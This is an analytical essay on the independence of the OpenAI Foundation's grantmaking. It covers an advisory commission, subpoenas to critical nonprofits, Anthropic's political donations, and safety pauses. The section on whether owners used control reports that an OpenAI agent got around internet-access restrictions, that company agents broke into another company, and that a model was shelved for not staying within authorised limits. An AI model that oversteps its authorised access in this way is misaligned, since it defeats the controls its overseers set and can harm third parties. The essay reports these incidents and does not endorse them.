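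Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which some critics have contrasted with OpenAI, is a better model for large, regular grants than for independence. Lars Rebien Sørensen had chaired both the foundation and its company since November 2025, so The Chronicle's description of the foundation's board as fully independent was already out of date when it was published in January 2026.

OpenAI convened a temporary commission in 2025 that made some of the same points. Its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who used to run the California Endowment. They recommended much more money for the nonprofit, more openness and a clearer separation between its charitable mission and the company's commercial interests. Their advice was not binding, and the commission disbanded after reporting.

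### How OpenAI and the Foundation have replied

The commission recommended the first community fund, and the Foundation has since repeated the fund. The critics' demand for more money has been the most successful, since approvals in 2026 were about 25 times what the nonprofit granted in 2025. The clearest response to their demand for independence is the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has no vote on the company's board. The attorneys general had already required a second such director, so the critics' arguments may have had little to do with the appointment.

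OpenAI did not answer The Chronicle's questions about how it would make grants or how much it expected to give each year. Its main defence is still Taylor's claim that a more successful company will give the nonprofit more to spend. This partly answers Howard's complaint that the Foundation gives too little. It does not address Bell's or Aguilar's complaints, because a director who accepts Taylor's claim has a reason to turn down grants that would make the company less successful.

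Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders intended is as important as the nonprofit's finances. If ChatGPT harmed millions of people, even $25 billion in medical grants might not make up for it. The Foundation would then do more good by changing the product, or by paying someone who could show that it needed changing.

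### Subpoenas to critics

During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation, a member of Eyes on OpenAI. OpenAI demanded internal messages about the groups' organising and funding, and looked for links to Musk.

The subpoenas might have helped OpenAI defend itself against Musk's $134 billion claim if they had produced evidence that he had secretly paid for a public campaign against the company. But the nonprofits saw them as intimidation, and thought the suggestion of ties to Musk could damage their credibility. Ross, whom OpenAI had chosen for its own commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

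A subpoena can discourage criticism even if the company means no harm. Small groups may struggle to pay their lawyers, as the Rockefeller Family Fund's leaders warned after their own dispute with Congress. The groups' allies may also start to worry about what they put in writing.

OpenAI sent legal demands to some members of the coalition, but its Foundation gave another member, PICO, $450,000 with few conditions. The grant complicates the claim that OpenAI was trying to intimidate the coalition. Most likely, different people made the two decisions for different reasons. If so, OpenAI's lawyers could not stop the grant or did not try.

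Charities are often reluctant to criticise a grantmaker that might support them, and a fund this large has many possible applicants. A group that wants $300,000 for a housing project has a reason not to sign a letter about OpenAI's safety record, even if nobody threatens it. This effect is almost impossible to measure, because it is hard to tell whether a charity didn't sign to protect its chances of a grant or because it wasn't interested.

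### Political money from the companies and their executives

Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation led by Republican and Democratic strategists, and it gave another $20 million in July. It said the group could use both gifts for public education and policy work but not to influence the election of any candidate.

The $40 million is about what the OpenAI Foundation gave all its grantees combined in 2025. If Public First Action spent the whole amount on lobbying, the OpenAI Foundation would need 40 years to match it under its $1 million annual lobbying cap. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could not contribute at all because it bars lobbying and political giving.

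Anthropic says the rules it wants mean "*more* scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and some of those rules would probably cost it money. In July it called for developers to test dangerous models, submit the results to independent evaluation and face civil penalties. It also wanted governments to be able to slow or block a release that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. If a government did so in the week before a major launch, Anthropic could lose billions.

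Other parts of the programme would help Anthropic. Tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and curbs on copying American models would hold back its Chinese competitors. The company wants the transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so they would not burden small firms. But if Anthropic already does most of the required testing, a large rival that does less would have to spend more to comply.

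The gifts are therefore some evidence that an AI company will pay for rules that bind it, and weaker evidence that it will accept a loss. They are not evidence about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trust's appointees could not have approved either gift without votes from other directors, though they may have supported both. Anthropic made the first gift two months before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. It made the second while one of the trust's seats was empty and the board was evenly split between the trust's appointees and other directors.

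Executives at OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz back Leading the Future, a political group that favours lighter regulation of AI. Their money does not come from the OpenAI Foundation either. An executive who opposes a safety law can spend as much as he likes to defeat politicians who support it, but legal limits on charities prevent a Foundation director who favours the law from using the Foundation's money to support or oppose candidates.

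### Whether the owners used control instead

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it paused more of its work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

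Any of these decisions could have cost OpenAI more than a hostile campaign would have. For instance, if shelving the model lost the company $100 million in sales, that would be more than twice what the Foundation granted in 2025. If the Foundation's safety committee had ordered the pauses, it would have had a large effect without paying any campaigners.

But OpenAI's executives had their own reasons to stop. The company's agents had broken into another company, and a further incident could have led to lawsuits or new laws. The timing of the pauses fits a decision by management just as well as an order from the committee. A dated order would show which it was, as would testimony like the kind the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave about two earlier requests for delay.

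Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety. The same article says the committee has the final say on releasing new models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release a week earlier. If so, the committee must at least have allowed that release, in addition to its known record of delay.

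Christiano joined the committee that month. He wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he hoped to help reduce the risk from inside.

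Christiano's statement also gives a good reason to fund outsiders. He thinks the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That requires someone with access and expertise to check the companies' claims, and he now sits on the board of a charity that could pay for such checks at every major developer.

It is even harder to attribute decisions at Anthropic to its trust. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company halted some outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. The trustees could have influenced these decisions only through the directors they had chosen, who then held half the filled seats. The trust's choice for the seat that Jay Kreps left in May would be a better sign of its priorities. An AI safety researcher, for example, would know what to ask if the company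 paused training again.

### When a conflict would become visible

The Foundation has had substantial money for a little over a year, and most of its large grants are less than eight months old. It is already possible to see which fields it prefers and how quickly it can hire people and approve grants, but most of the research it has funded has not been published yet, so it is too early to tell how it behaves when a grantee's findings hurt OpenAI.

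In the earlier cases, companies generally complained about published work, not the grants that paid for it. Exxon complained after the Columbia reporters' articles came out, and Lorillard objected to advertisements that were already on the air. A study of teenagers and chatbots that began in the summer of 2026 might not appear in a journal until 2028, and OpenAI would probably have nothing specific to object to until then.

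Renewals will come sooner. PICO's grant was part of a round announced in December 2025, and the second community fund included only a few returning grantees. With so much turnover, one critic losing its grant would prove very little. It would be more informative if the Foundation kept funding PICO while the coalition campaigned for the Foundation to sell OpenAI shares.

The public record also lags behind the grants. Altman signed the nonprofit's 2024 tax return on 17 November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), and the 2025 return became public about a year later. If the Foundation keeps to that timetable, a full list of the organisations it paid in 2026 will not be public until late 2027. The Foundation could publish the list much earlier, with the terms of each grant, which would let researchers start comparing what those organisations say about OpenAI before and after they were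 paid.
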